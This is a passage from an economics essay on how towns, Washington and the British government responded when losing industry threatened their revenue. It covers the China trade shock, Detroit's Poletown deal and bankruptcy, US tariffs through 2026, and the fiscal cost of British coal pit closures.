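The later history is more encouraging for places than for people. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Places versus people*, used government records on individual workers to follow exposed commuting zones from 2000 to 2019. The figures below are for a zone one standard deviation more exposed than another, a substantial but not extreme difference. They are percentages of the zone's working-age population in 2000:

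| Change in jobs since 2000 | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Factory jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |

Exposed places gained more jobs than they had lost, though it took over a decade. More than half of the new jobs were in health care and education, and most of the others were in shops, restaurants and hotels. These industries mostly pay less than manufacturing did.

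The new jobs went largely to new workers, including many young adults who had been children in 2000 and immigrants in their first American job. Women, graduates and Hispanic Americans gained disproportionately. The people who had worked in factories in 2000 were more likely to end up in lower-paid work outside manufacturing. Contrary to what economists expected, they were less likely to move to another area. Population grew faster than employment, so the share of working-age adults with a job was still about one percentage point lower in 2019.

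This only partly helped town budgets. More residents and jobs mean fewer empty houses and more spending in shops, so total revenue probably recovered in many places. Revenue per resident may not have, because incomes per person fell, hospitals and schools are often exempt from property tax, and that tax pays part of public school teachers' salaries. Autor and colleagues also found more children and old people in exposed places, and both groups use a lot of public services. They suggest that federal pensions and health insurance for retired factory workers may have paid for many of the new jobs. That would have been a large hidden transfer, but it went to residents and hospitals, not to town governments. They list the lasting effect on public services as an open question.

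This research also complicates the last step of the mechanism, in which residents leave, because people mostly stayed during the China shock. Youngstown and Detroit, however, lost more than half of their people. One reason for the difference is that population loss in the old industrial cities of the Midwest often came decades after the jobs began to disappear. Another is that a family that moves from Detroit to a suburb stays in the same commuting zone, even though the city loses a taxpayer.

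### Raising tax rates

A town can replace the revenue it loses when property values fall by raising its tax rate. If values fall by a tenth, raising the rate by about a ninth brings in the same money as before. The effective rate can also rise without a vote if assessors are slow to lower the values on the tax roll. Feler and Senses cite an estimate by the economist Byron Lutz that local officials offset about 60% of a change in house prices through the effective rate. This helps explain why Feler and Senses found that tax revenue fell much less than house values.

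Towns can raise tax rates only so far. Some states, such as California, limit property taxes by law, and taxpayers can move out of a city far more easily than out of a country. Andrew Haughwout, Robert Inman and two other economists estimated in 2004 that Houston, New York and Philadelphia were already near the point where higher rates would bring in hardly any more money. Minneapolis, the fourth big American city they studied, still had room to raise its rates. In a declining town, higher rates also fall on people whose incomes have just dropped, and the wealthier residents who could pay more can often leave most easily.

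### Tax breaks for employers

Most towns also tried the opposite, cutting taxes for companies that promised to come or stay. Burge and Wu (2017) note that state and local governments have long offered such breaks in special zones to attract investment and workers.

Whether a tax break pays for itself depends mostly on how often it changes a company's mind. Suppose an employer and its workers would normally bring a town taxes of T a year, and the town gives up a share s of that. Let p be the chance that the break tips the decision. If it does, the town gains (1 − s)T that it would not have had. If the company would have come anyway, the town has given away sT for nothing. The average result is:

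p(1 − s)T − (1 − p)sT = (p − s)T

A town gains revenue from a tax break only if the chance that the break changes a company's decision about where to locate is larger than the share of taxes the town gives up. For example, a break that gives up 30% of the taxes has to change the decision more than 30% of the time.

The economist Timothy Bartik reviewed estimates of p in 2018 and concluded that typical incentives tip the decisions of between 2% and 25% of the companies that receive them. Even at the top of that range, a town loses money if it gives up more than a quarter of the taxes. The formula also leaves out the cost of schools and roads for any new residents, which makes the deal worse. Treating p as a single value is a simplification, since a bigger break should tip more companies, but a town has to offer a lot to raise it much.

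Cailin Slattery and Owen Zidar reached a similar conclusion in a 2020 review of state and local incentives. The large deals that governments negotiate with single companies cost well over $100,000 per promised job on average. The review found some evidence that attracting a company adds jobs in its own industry, but no strong evidence that it makes the wider local economy grow faster. Poorer places paid more per job, which makes sense because desperate towns have less bargaining power.

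Tax breaks are easier to justify as a way to create jobs than as a way to raise revenue. Bartik argues that a new job is worth considerably more in a distressed area, where it is more likely to go to someone who would otherwise be unemployed. Michael Greenstone, Richard Hornbeck and Enrico Moretti found in 2010 that existing factories became about 12% more productive within five years when a very large plant opened in their county, compared with factories in counties that narrowly lost the same plant. Slattery and Zidar did not find such clear benefits in a later and larger set of deals. Some of what one town gains is also lost by another, so the country as a whole gains much less from the competition.

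A town can at least write conditions into its deal with a company. Ohio gave GM more than $60 million in tax credits for its Lordstown plant, which had hired the Campbell steelworkers. When GM closed the plant in 2019, years before the agreement allowed, the state made it repay $28 million.

### Clearing land for a factory

In 1980, Detroit learned that GM planned to close its old Cadillac and Fisher Body factories in the city. GM offered to build a replacement there if the city could supply a cleared site of about 500 acres with rail and highway access. The city chose Poletown, a neighbourhood on the border with Hamtramck, and used eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use with compensation. This displaced 4,200 people, along with many businesses, churches and schools, according to *Overcoming Poletown* (Somin, 2004).

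Residents sued, and the Michigan Supreme Court decided *Poletown Neighborhood Council v City of Detroit* (1981) only ten days after the hearing. The five justices in the majority accepted the legislature's view that relieving unemployment was a public purpose. They agreed that courts should look harder at a taking that benefits one particular company, and that the public benefit had to be "clear and significant". They found that a large new car plant in a city with such high unemployment met that test.

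Two justices dissented. John Fitzgerald objected that almost any business could promise jobs and tax revenue, so there was virtually no limit to what a city could take. James Ryan pointed out that once GM owned the land, nobody could make it employ a particular number of people. The Michigan Supreme Court overruled its decision in 2004, in a case about land near Detroit's airport, holding that a county could not take property to hand it to private companies in this way.

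Ryan's dissent also gives unusually direct evidence of motive. He wrote that it was evident to everyone involved that Detroit would lose at least 6,000 jobs if GM left, and that "the loss of millions of dollars in real estate and income tax revenues" would follow, as quoted in the Michigan Supreme Court record. Detroit saw the threat to its revenue and tried to keep the jobs in place before the loss occurred. The hopeful forecast about AI describes the same pattern, though here the government was a city. Revenue was only one of Detroit's reasons, and the jobs mattered in their own right.

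The bargain turned out badly. City officials and GM had promised about 6,150 jobs, but the plant opened in 1985 with about 3,000, partly because robots did so much of the work, according to Crawford (2018). Accounts of the early years differ. Michigan Capitol Confidential, a free-market think tank's news site, collected newspaper figures of 4,100 to 4,200 workers in 1993 and 1994, 3,200 hourly workers in 1996 and 1,619 employees in 2013. City Journal reports that the suppliers officials had hoped to attract never came. Somin, who helped write a legal brief against the original ruling, stresses that the court had required no binding promise in return for the land.

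Clearing the site cost over $200 million, and the city sold it to GM for $8 million, according to the Michigan Supreme Court record. The difference comes to about $31,000 for each promised job and $64,000 for each job that existed when the plant opened. If 6,000 workers had all lived in Detroit, earned $25,000 a year and paid the new city income tax rate of 3%, the city would have collected $4.5 million a year and taken 43 years to recover the money. Property tax would have helped, but the city had also offered GM a reduction of about $120 million over twelve years.

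The deal looks less foolish from the city's point of view, because much of the $200 million came from federal grants and loans, while the taxes would go to Detroit. A city can sensibly use federal money to attract a factory even when the country as a whole gets back less than it puts in.

### Borrowing, and Detroit's bankruptcy

Detroit went further than most cities in all of these ways. Its population fell from a peak of about 1.85 million in 1950 to about 700,000 by 2013. Carmakers had been moving production to the suburbs and to other states since the 1950s. White families were also leaving the city to avoid living near black families, and new highways and cheap federal mortgages made it easy to leave.

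Detroit introduced an income tax in 1962, a tax on utility bills around 1970 and a tax on casinos in 1999. Voters raised the income tax on residents from 2% to 3% in 1981, the year of the Poletown ruling. Nathan Bomey and John Gallagher of the *Detroit Free Press* examined decades of accounts for *How Detroit Went Broke* (2013) and found that, despite these taxes, the city's revenue fell by about 40% after inflation between 1962 and 2012. The taxable value of its property fell by 77% over roughly the same period. By the end of that period, homeowners faced some of the highest property tax rates of any large American city, and nearly half of owners had not paid their 2011 bills.

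Balanced-budget rules make it harder for American cities to borrow, but cities can get around them, most commonly by promising workers pensions and paying too little into the fund. Detroit had been doing that, and in 2005 and 2006 it borrowed about $1.4 billion to cover the shortfall. It also signed contracts with banks to protect itself against rising interest rates. After rates collapsed in 2008, the contracts cost the city tens of millions of dollars a year. The borrowing gave Detroit time, but its tax base kept shrinking, so each remaining taxpayer bore more of the debt.

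Michigan made Detroit's budget problems worse by cutting the revenue it shared with the city by nearly half, or about $160 million a year. The state lost nearly half of its factory jobs between 2000 and 2010 and was short of money itself. Feler and Senses's findings would lead one to expect such a cut when a town and the rest of its state get into trouble together.

In March 2013, Michigan's governor put an emergency manager, Kevyn Orr, in charge of Detroit's finances. Orr filed for bankruptcy in July and put the city's debts at about $18 billion, the most of any American city to go bankrupt. About 40% of the street lights did not work, and the police took nearly an hour on average to reach the most urgent calls. People still disagree about how much lost industry was to blame. Critics of the city point to corruption and to generous benefits for retirees, who outnumbered city workers by about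 two to one. Wallace Turbeville of Demos, a left-leaning think tank, argued in 2013 that the $18 billion figure was misleading and that the immediate crisis came from falling revenue, state funding cuts and the city's contracts with banks. Other places lost their industry without going bankrupt. Pittsburgh lost its steel jobs in the same years as Youngstown, but Autor and colleagues count it among the few big cities that recovered, thanks to hospitals, robotics and software.

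Detroit left bankruptcy in December 2014 with about $7 billion less debt. Most retired city workers took a 4.5% pension cut and lost their annual increases for inflation. The state contributed about $195 million to limit the pension cuts, only slightly more than it had been withholding from Detroit every year.

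## What did Washington do while Chinese imports displaced factory workers?

Washington mostly paid out more in benefits, which required no new decision, and turned down requests for protection from imports. Imports from China surged after 2000 and levelled off around 2010, but Washington first imposed broad tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018. Revenue did not become a main argument for tariffs until 2025.

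### Benefits that rose without a vote

When a factory closes, its workers can claim unemployment pay, food aid or an early pension under rules that Congress wrote years before. Spending goes up although nobody in Washington has decided anything. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, measured this effect between 1990 and 2007, using the measure of exposure to imports that Feler and Senses later borrowed for town budgets. For each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker, they estimated how much more each resident of a commuting zone received in benefits per year:

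| Benefit | Extra dollars per resident | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All benefits | 57.73 | 18.41 |
| Medical care, mainly Medicare and Medicaid | 18.27 | 11.84 |
| Social Security retirement pensions | 10.00 | 5.45 |
| Disability insurance | 8.40 | 2.21 |
| Federal income support, including food stamps | 7.20 | 2.35 |
| Education and training | 3.71 | 1.44 |
| Unemployment pay | 3.42 | 2.26 |
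| Trade Adjustment Assistance | 0.23 | 0.17 |

The standard error measures how uncertain each estimate is. An estimate less than about twice its standard error could easily be the result of chance. The total is therefore fairly reliable, as are the figures for disability insurance, income support and education. The figures for medical care (the largest item), pensions, unemployment pay and Trade Adjustment Assistance are imprecise.

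Disability insurance pays people whose health prevents them from working, and most who start claiming it continue until they retire or die. A factory closure in 2003 could therefore still be costing the government money in 2020. Disability payments rose by more than thirty times as much as payments from Trade Adjustment Assistance, the program Congress designed for workers who lose their jobs to imports. That program paid out only about $2 per resident in 2007.

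Benefits replaced little of the lost pay. The same $1,000 of imports reduced wage income by about $549 per working-age adult, an estimate more than three times its standard error. Working-age adults are about 64% of the population, so the $58 in benefits per resident comes to about $90 per working-age adult, or roughly a sixth of the lost wages. Much of that was medical care rather than cash. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that benefits in exposed places were still higher in 2019, mostly because of Social Security and Medicare, but made up for very little of the lost income.

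The benefits move money from taxpayers to claimants, so they are not a loss to the country as a whole. But higher taxes discourage some work and investment, and Autor and colleagues estimated that loss at about $33 a year per resident by 2007. They estimated a larger loss, about $112, from people who would have worked at the going wage but could not find a job.

### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962, when President Kennedy wanted authority to cut tariffs. The idea was that the country as a whole would gain from trade and should compensate the workers that trade harmed.

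A group of workers, their union, their employer or a state agency files a petition with the Department of Labor. An investigator checks whether imports contributed importantly to the layoffs, or whether the company moved the work abroad. If the department approves the petition, the workers can get free retraining, and weekly payments after their unemployment pay runs out, as long as they are in training. Workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could choose wage insurance instead. Under the most recent rules, it paid half the difference between the old wage and the new one, up to $10,000 over two years.

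Studies disagree about whether the program worked. In a 2012 evaluation for the Department of Labor, the research firm Mathematica compared participants with similar workers who had claimed only unemployment pay. Four years later, the participants were earning about $3,300 a year less. They had spent long periods in training while the others were working, and many had switched to new occupations. But participants may have had worse prospects to begin with, in ways the comparison could not account for.

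The economist Benjamin Hyman avoided this problem in a 2018 study. Some investigators approve more petitions than others, and which one a group of workers gets is largely luck. Workers whose petitions succeeded because they had a lenient investigator earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years than those who had a strict one, though the annual gain had disappeared by the end. This design is more convincing than Mathematica's, so retraining probably did help for a while.

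Wage insurance is the part most relevant to government revenue. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the age limit. Those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more in the long run. The program seems to have roughly paid for itself through extra taxes and lower unemployment benefits, so a government protecting its tax base would have had good reason to offer it to everyone.

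Congress instead let the whole program lapse on 1 July 2022. The Department of Labor stopped approving new petitions, though workers it had already approved kept their benefits. In 2002 and 2015 Congress had renewed the program together with the president's authority to negotiate trade deals, because some members would not vote for one without the other. By 2022 that authority had also lapsed, and the two parties could not agree on a package. The program had come to rely on trade deals for votes, so it lost support when there were no deals to pass.

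### Normal trade relations with China, 2000

Before 2000, Chinese goods already entered the US at the same low tariffs as goods from most other countries, but the president had to renew this arrangement every year, and Congress could block the renewal. The economists Justin Pierce and Peter Schott calculated that blocking it would have raised the average tariff on Chinese goods from about 4% to 37%. The US-China Relations Act of 2000 removed this threat by making the low rates permanent once China joined the World Trade Organization. Pierce and Schott found that the industries where tariffs could have risen the most lost the most jobs afterwards, apparently because companies now felt safe investing in China or buying from it.

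President Clinton gave two main reasons for the law. China would have to open its markets while the US only kept its existing tariffs, which he called "the equivalent of a one-way street", and trade would encourage political freedom in China. Most House Democrats voted against the law, many because unions expected job losses.

Revenue was not among the reasons. Tariff rates did not change, so the Treasury gave up no customs revenue, and the federal government had a record surplus of $236 billion that year. If any officials worried that fewer factory workers would mean less income tax, that worry had no visible effect on the debate.

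### Steel, hangers and tyres, 2002 to 2009

In March 2002, President George W. Bush put tariffs of up to 30% on many kinds of steel. About thirty American steel companies had gone bankrupt since the late 1990s, and Bush said the industry needed time to adjust to a surge of imports, mostly from countries other than China. The industry also employed many workers in Ohio, Pennsylvania and West Virginia, where presidential elections were close. Bankrupt steel companies were leaving billions of dollars of unfunded pensions to a federal insurer, but officials justified the tariffs as a way to help the industry restructure, not to protect public money.

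Bush removed the tariffs in December 2003, well before they were due to end, and said they had achieved their purpose. The World Trade Organization had just ruled against them, and the European Union was about to put tariffs on more than $2 billion of American goods.

The 2000 law on trade with China had come with a safeguard. Under Section 421, an industry could ask for temporary protection if a surge of Chinese goods was disrupting its market. The US International Trade Commission, an independent federal agency, would investigate, and the president would make the decision. Companies and unions brought six cases while Bush was president. The commission found disruption in four of them:

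- pedestal actuators, which raise and lower the seats of mobility scooters
- wire hangers
- iron fittings for water pipes
- welded steel pipe

Bush refused relief in all four cases. He argued that tariffs on Chinese goods would mostly shift orders to other foreign suppliers, and that the costs to American buyers would exceed the gains to producers. In the hanger case, those buyers included thousands of small dry cleaners. These are reasonable economic arguments, but they leave out the taxes that hanger makers and their workers would have kept paying.

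The only successful case came in 2009, when the United Steelworkers union complained that imports of Chinese tyres had tripled in four years while about 5,000 American tyre workers lost their jobs. President Obama imposed an extra tariff of 35%, falling to 25% in the third year, and said that he was enforcing the trade rules China had agreed to. Three years later he said the tariff had saved jobs.

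Gary Hufbauer and Sean Lowry of the Peterson Institute, a think tank that favours open trade, estimated that the tariff on Chinese tyres saved at most 1,200 jobs and cost American buyers about $1.1 billion in 2011, or more than $900,000 per job. Many of the extra tyres came from other countries. Raising money was not a stated aim, and the tariff would have been a poor way to protect income tax revenue, since the cost per job was far more than a tyre worker would pay in income tax.

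### The tariffs of 2018

Donald Trump imposed the first broad tariffs of the period. In 2018 he put tariffs on steel and aluminium, citing national security. He also put them on a growing list of Chinese goods, citing what his officials described as theft and forced transfer of American technology. Within two years, the average tariff on Chinese imports rose from about 3% to about 20%.

Revenue was now a political argument for the tariffs, though not part of the legal case. In December 2018, Trump called himself "a Tariff Man" and boasted of the billions coming in. Customs duties roughly doubled, from $35 billion in fiscal year 2017 to $71 billion in 2019, when they made up about 2% of federal receipts.

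David Autor, Anne Beck, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson examined the results in *Help for the Heartland?* (2024). They compared places by how much the tariffs protected local industries, how much foreign retaliation hurt them, and how much the government paid local farmers in compensation.

- The tariffs did not noticeably raise or lower employment in the industries they protected.
- Retaliation by China and others reduced employment, mostly in farming.
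- The payments to farmers made up for only part of that loss.
- People in protected places became less likely to identify as Democrats and more likely to vote for Trump in 2020 and for Republicans in Congress.

Retaliation reduced this political gain only slightly. Voters apparently rewarded the attempt to protect their industries even though it brought no jobs, so a president had good reason to use tariffs even if they didn't restore taxable wages.

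The payments to farmers came to about $23 billion, roughly half of the extra customs revenue in fiscal years 2018 and 2019. Farmers had lost sales because of a decision in Washington, and the Agriculture Department could pay them from an existing fund without a new vote. Former factory workers got no similar program.

President Biden kept most of the tariffs on China. In 2024 he raised the rate on Chinese electric cars to 100%, citing unfair subsidies and the need to protect new American factories.

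### Tariffs as a source of revenue, 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Trump went much further and put tariffs on almost every country. He declared trade deficits and drug smuggling national emergencies so that he could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law. This time, revenue was an open aim. He promised in his inaugural address to "tariff and tax foreign countries to enrich our citizens", and later suggested that tariffs might replace much of the income tax.

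Federal revenue rose by $317 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to CBO (2025), and customs duties provided more than a third of the increase. Importers in the US pay the tariffs and pass on much of the cost to their customers, so most of the tariff revenue came from Americans.

Under the Constitution only Congress can levy taxes, so the government's lawyer, John Sauer, told the Supreme Court instead that these tariffs were meant to regulate trade. "The fact that they raise revenue is only incidental," he said. Two months earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned that having to refund them would be "terrible for the Treasury".

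On 20 February 2026 the court ruled, by six to three, that the emergency law does not authorize tariffs. The government then owed importers the $166 billion it had collected under that law, according to Quartz (2026). In August, Fortune (2026) reported that CBO expected customs duties to come in $250 billion below its earlier projection for the year. The final figures combine totals from Burns (2026), in *US annual budget gap hits nearly $2 trillion, largest in 5 years*, with gross duties and refunds from Baranovsky (2026), in *Charted*:

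| Customs duties, billions of dollars | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gross duties | about 202 | 317.8 |
| Refunds | 7.5 | 144.6 |
| Net duties | about 195 | 173.2 |
| Net duties as a share of federal receipts | 3.7% | 3.2% |

Trump and Bessent promised to recover the lost income by other legal means, as Wiseman (2026) reported in *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall*. They moved quickly:

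- Trump first imposed a 10% tariff on imports from around the world under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs for only 150 days.
- Those tariffs expired on 24 July. New ones of 10% and 12.5% on most imports took effect the same day, according to Law360's *US To Impose Widespread Tariffs As Temporary Duties Expire*. The legal reason was now that foreign governments were doing too little to stop trade in goods made with forced labour.
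- In November the US Trade Representative found that 14 economies were producing too many manufactured goods and so harming American commerce, and proposed further tariffs. The rates run from 10% on Singapore to 20% on China, and up to 35% on Vietnam if there is no trade agreement, according to Voice of America's *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners* (2026). They could start in January 2027, as Almazora (2026) notes in *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners*.

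The stated reason for the tariffs changed from trade deficits to forced labour to overproduction, but the goal of high tariffs on nearly everyone stayed the same. Sarah Bianchi, a former US trade official, told Wiseman that the new investigations looked like a pretext. The proposed tariffs may not reduce overproduction, and Gundermann (2026) argues in *USTR's Overcapacity Findings* that they will make the problem harder to solve.

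Bessent expected the replacements to raise about as much in 2026 as tariffs had in 2025, according to *Vance* (Suter, 2026), a report for The Hill. They fell short, and net duties were $19.2 billion in October 2026, down from $31.3 billion a year earlier, according to *US starts 2027 fiscal year with record October budget deficit* (Lawder, 2026).

This is the period's best evidence that Washington used trade policy to defend its revenue. But that revenue came from the tariffs themselves, which were only a year old, and not from the taxes that factory workers used to pay. The budget gap also came largely from other sources. A July 2025 law cut taxes so deeply that CBO expected it to add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years, and officials pointed to tariff income as a way to cover the cost.

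Revenue was also not the only aim. At the 2026 Republican convention, Trump promised $5,000 to every adult citizen if his party kept control of Congress, and Vice President Vance said the tariffs were raising plenty of money to share, according to *No, Tariffs Can't Fund $5,000 Dividends to All Adult US Citizens* (Higgs, 2026). With about 240 million adult citizens, the payments would cost $1.2 trillion, about seven times the net duties of 2026. The offer suggests that the budget was not the government's first concern.

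### Was the loss too small to notice?

The federal government may have delayed so long because it had little to lose. In *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (2025), Autor, Dorn and Hanson call the 1.5 to 2 million factory jobs lost between 2000 and 2007 modest relative to the whole American labour market.

The estimates in *The China Syndrome* give a second way to work out the cost to the Treasury. Imports from China grew by $2,980 per worker between 1990 and 2007, and Autor and colleagues attribute 48% of that growth to changes within China. Applying the wage loss of $549 per working-age adult, and the combined federal tax rate of 24% from the earlier example of a worker on $44,000, gives:

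$549 × 0.64 × 2.98 × 48% ≈ $500 of lost wages per resident

$500 × 300 million residents × 24% ≈ $36 billion a year

That is 1.4% of federal receipts in 2007, the same share as the earlier estimate based on job counts. The extra benefits, about $83 per resident by 2007, add another $25 billion. Together they come to 2.4% of receipts.

The true figure is probably lower. Like the estimates for town budgets, these are relative, so they leave out gains that the whole country shared, including higher taxable profits for companies that bought cheap Chinese parts. Autor and colleagues report that in most economic models the US gains slightly overall from China's opening, even though many places ended up worse off.

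Officials would also have struggled to see the loss. Economists had expected the harm from trade to spread thinly across the country, and *The China Syndrome* appeared three years after the import surge levelled off. Half a dozen large programs paid the extra benefits, and the federal budget had no line for the cost of Chinese imports.

Still, the small size of the loss only partly excuses Washington's inaction. In 2001, Congress passed tax cuts worth $1.35 trillion over ten years, more than twice as much per year as the estimated cost of the China shock. A government willing to give up that much revenue on purpose was unlikely to fight for a smaller amount, even if it had known exactly how much the closures cost. Its inaction is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if it were losing 10 or 20% of its revenue.

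The timing of the tariffs suggests that they were meant to win votes rather than protect revenue. A government worried about revenue would have had the most reason to act in 2009 or 2010, when the import surge was near its peak and the recession had cut federal revenue to its lowest share of GDP in about sixty years. The only notable new barrier to Chinese competition in those years was the tariff on tyres. Broad tariffs came in 2018, after factory employment had been recovering for eight years. By then, as Autor and colleagues describe, the places that Chinese imports had hit hardest were electing more politicians from the right wing of the Republican party, often in place of moderate Democrats.

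## Why did Britain close coal mines when closure cost the Treasury money?

The British government wanted to stop subsidising coal and to break the power of the miners' union, and ministers declined to estimate how much tax revenue the closures would lose. An Oxford economist estimated the loss in 1984, before most of the mines had closed, and again in 1992, when the government announced another large round of closures. Coal is therefore a better test of the forecast than the China shock, whose cost economists measured only after the jobs had gone. The closures probably cost the Treasury money for several years, but it is much less clear whether they still did ten or twenty years later.

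The state had owned the mines since 1947. The National Coal Board ran them and sold most of the coal to the state electricity company, and taxpayers covered the Board's losses. In March 1984 the National Union of Mineworkers began a strike against pit closures, and it was defeated a year later. More than 200,000 miners, about 90% of the workforce, lost their jobs between 1980 and 1994, according to *Job displacement costs of phasing out coal* (Rud, Simmons and colleagues, 2022).

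### Glyn's sum

Three months into the strike, the economist Andrew Glyn compared what the government would save by closing the costliest pits with what it would lose (*Closures*, 1984). These pits produced 12% of the Coal Board's output and lost £275 million, about half of the Board's total losses in 1982–83. They employed about 40,000 miners. Another 35,000 jobs depended on them, some elsewhere in the Coal Board and most in industries that supplied the pits, such as steel and engineering.

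Closing the pits would save the government £275 million but cost it £480 million in lost tax, unemployment benefits and redundancy pay for the 75,000 people put out of work, or about £6,400 each. The government would be £205 million worse off.

Glyn's other figures lead to the same answer by a different route. The coal was worth about £475 million a year, and he reckoned that the workers would be up to £70 a week worse off without their jobs:

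75,000 × £70 × 52 weeks ≈ £273 million

The workers would bear £273 million of the lost coal's value through lower incomes. Everyone else would bear the rest, about £200 million, mostly through the government's budget.

In December he repeated the exercise for four of the pits whose planned closure had set off the strike. The figures, from *Uneconomics of pit closures* (Glyn 1984), are in pounds per miner per week. The last column divides the subsidy by the cost of closure, which gives the share of the lost jobs that would have to stay lost for closure to cost the government money.

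| Pit | Cost to government of closure | Subsidy saved | Net cost | Break-even share of jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortonwood | 295 | 74 | 221 | 25% |
| Herrington | 281 | 82 | 199 | 29% |
| Bullcliffe Wood | 467 | 251 | 216 | 54% |
| Snowdown | 260 | 232 | 28 | 89% |

Closing the whole group of costly pits in the June calculation would have cost the government money only if more than 57% of the jobs stayed lost. Glyn assumed that all of them would. If new jobs had replaced half of them, closing the group would have saved the government money, but closing Cortonwood would still have cost it money.

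The relevant measure is employment across the whole economy. If a redundant miner takes a warehouse job that would otherwise have gone to someone who is now claiming benefits, the Treasury gains nothing. With around three million people unemployed, Glyn thought this would usually happen. He also assumed the coal could be sold. Unsold coal earns nothing, so a pit that produces it needs a much larger subsidy.

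Glyn worked for the miners' union on its economic case and published both articles in *Militant*, a Trotskyist newspaper, so he was not neutral. His arithmetic is sound, but he chose the assumption about jobs that suited the union best.

### The economists who disagreed

Several economists published rival estimates during the strike, some for television programmes. David Williams compared them in *The cost of pit closures* and found that they differed widely. For a loss of 20,000 jobs, the study most favourable to the Coal Board estimated that closures would bring a net gain by the second year, rising to more than £500 million a year by the fifth. The least favourable study forecast a loss of £270 million in the first year, about £110 million in each of the next four and £70 million a year after that.

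Much of the gap came from assumptions about jobs. Some studies assumed that most miners would find other work within two or three years, while Glyn expected a virtually permanent rise in unemployment. The studies also disagreed about how many other people would lose their jobs when miners spent less. Some put this loss almost as high as the loss of mining jobs.

Williams also doubted that the Coal Board's accounts were a good guide to what closures would save:

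- The recorded losses included compensation for subsidence and pensions for former miners, which the Board would owe even if it closed every pit.
- Each pit carried a share of the Board's national overheads. If one pit closed, most of those costs would simply move to the others.
- The price of coal was partly arbitrary. Glyn thought that a fair price, compared with oil, would have brought the Board more than £1.5 billion extra in 1983–84. Other experts thought that the electricity company was paying too much, because imported coal was sometimes cheaper.

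Pensions and overheads strengthen Glyn's case because they made the savings from closing a pit smaller than its recorded loss. The price of coal could support either side. So the case for closure as a way to save public money depended heavily on new jobs appearing quickly.

### What ministers said when MPs asked

MPs asked for an official estimate of this sum soon after the strike began. In April 1984 the Labour MP Dave Nellist asked what closures would cost in benefits, income tax and national insurance over one, five and ten years. The energy minister Giles Shaw replied that "there is no formula" for such estimates, according to Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament, but he was sure that the country would benefit in the long run. In December a Conservative MP asked for the net saving to the taxpayer from closing uneconomic pits. Hansard records that the minister instead gave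 the gross saving, saying that the worst 10% of capacity had lost over £350 million.

The question came up again in October 1992, when the government announced that British Coal, as the Coal Board was now called, would close 31 of its remaining pits within months. Tim Eggar, the energy minister, met MPs from mining areas but could not answer the questions about the cost that they had sent him in advance. Bill Cash, a member of Eggar's own party, asked where to find the documents that justified the closures.

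The journalist David Utting (1992), in *Britain in Crisis*, answered the MPs' questions in that weekend's newspaper, using Glyn's new calculations. Glyn expected 78,600 people to lose their jobs. They included 31,400 at British Coal, 31,500 at its contractors and suppliers, and 15,700 in businesses that depended on their spending. Utting set out the cost in the first year:

| Item | £ million |
|---|---|
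| Redundancy pay, about £24,000 for each British Coal worker | 756 |
| Lost tax and extra benefits, about £8,000 per lost job | 621 |
| Clearing and sealing the pits, £5 million each | 155 |
| Helping miners find new work | 40 |
| Total cost | 1,572 |
| Subsidy saved | about 300 |
| Net cost | about 1,270 |

A few months later, Glyn estimated the cost in *Coal* at £1.2 billion in the first year and £0.5 billion a year after that. He allowed for new jobs in the gas industry, which would reduce the number out of work to about 65,000. At £8,000 each, that comes to £520 million a year. He subtracted hardly any subsidy because he believed the 31 pits were almost breaking even.

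Michael Heseltine, the trade and industry secretary, put the subsidy needed to keep the pits open at £100 million a month. At that rate, closure would save money from the second year even if none of the workers ever found a job. But Heseltine's officials confirmed to Utting that the figure assumed nobody would buy the coal at any price. Utting estimated that British Coal could sell it on the world market at a loss of about £300 million a year. On that estimate, closure would cost the government money in later years if more than about 58% of the jobs stayed lost, almost the same as the break-even share in 1984.

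Four weeks after the announcement, the Conservative MP Winston Churchill, grandson of the wartime prime minister, asked the Treasury to study the lost taxes and extra benefits. According to Hansard (1992), the minister Stephen Dorrell declined, telling him that there was "no means of accurately assessing these costs". He argued that the net cost of closing a pit depended on what would happen if it stayed open. Electricity customers, taxpayers or people who relied on other public services would then have to pay for the subsidy. He said jobs would be lost elsewhere whichever group paid, and nobody could say how many.

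Dorrell was right that a subsidy has costs elsewhere, since a family that pays more for electricity spends less in shops. But benefits for unemployed miners also have to come from taxes, borrowing or cuts to other services, so if closure costs the government more than the subsidy does, it causes more of the damage Dorrell described. His argument therefore supported doing the study that the government refused. Uncertainty was also a weak excuse for refusing, since ministers published an extremely uncertain figure of £100 million a month for the cost of keeping the pits open.

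The prime minister, John Major, gave a similar account when a Labour MP asked how he had allowed for the cost of unemployment. According to Hansard, he replied that he had considered the continuing cost of mining coal that had no market, and the measures that would help miners find new jobs. He gave no figure for benefits or lost tax.

Ministers expected the unemployment to be temporary. They reasoned that workers leaving an unproductive industry would become available to more productive employers, wages would adjust, and total employment would recover. The Department of Employment told MPs that employment should return broadly to its previous level. Glyn replied that wages and prices adjust slowly, and he found the ministers' claim not credible when unemployment was climbing above three million.

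### What happened to the miners

Rud and colleagues followed 2,152 people who lost their jobs in coal mining between 1979 and 1995. They used a government earnings survey that tracks employees by their national insurance number, even if they move house or change employer. They matched each miner with a manual worker in manufacturing of similar age, pay and hours, usually in the same county, and compared the two over the next 15 years.

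| Years after losing the job | Gap in employment, percentage points | Gap in earnings, as a share of old pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 92% |
| 2 | 59 | 77% |
| 5 | 39 | 58% |
| 10 | 25 | 44% |
| 15 | 19 | 28% |

Over 15 years, the average miner lost about six years' pay. Those who found work earned roughly 40% less per hour at first and about 20% less after 15 years.

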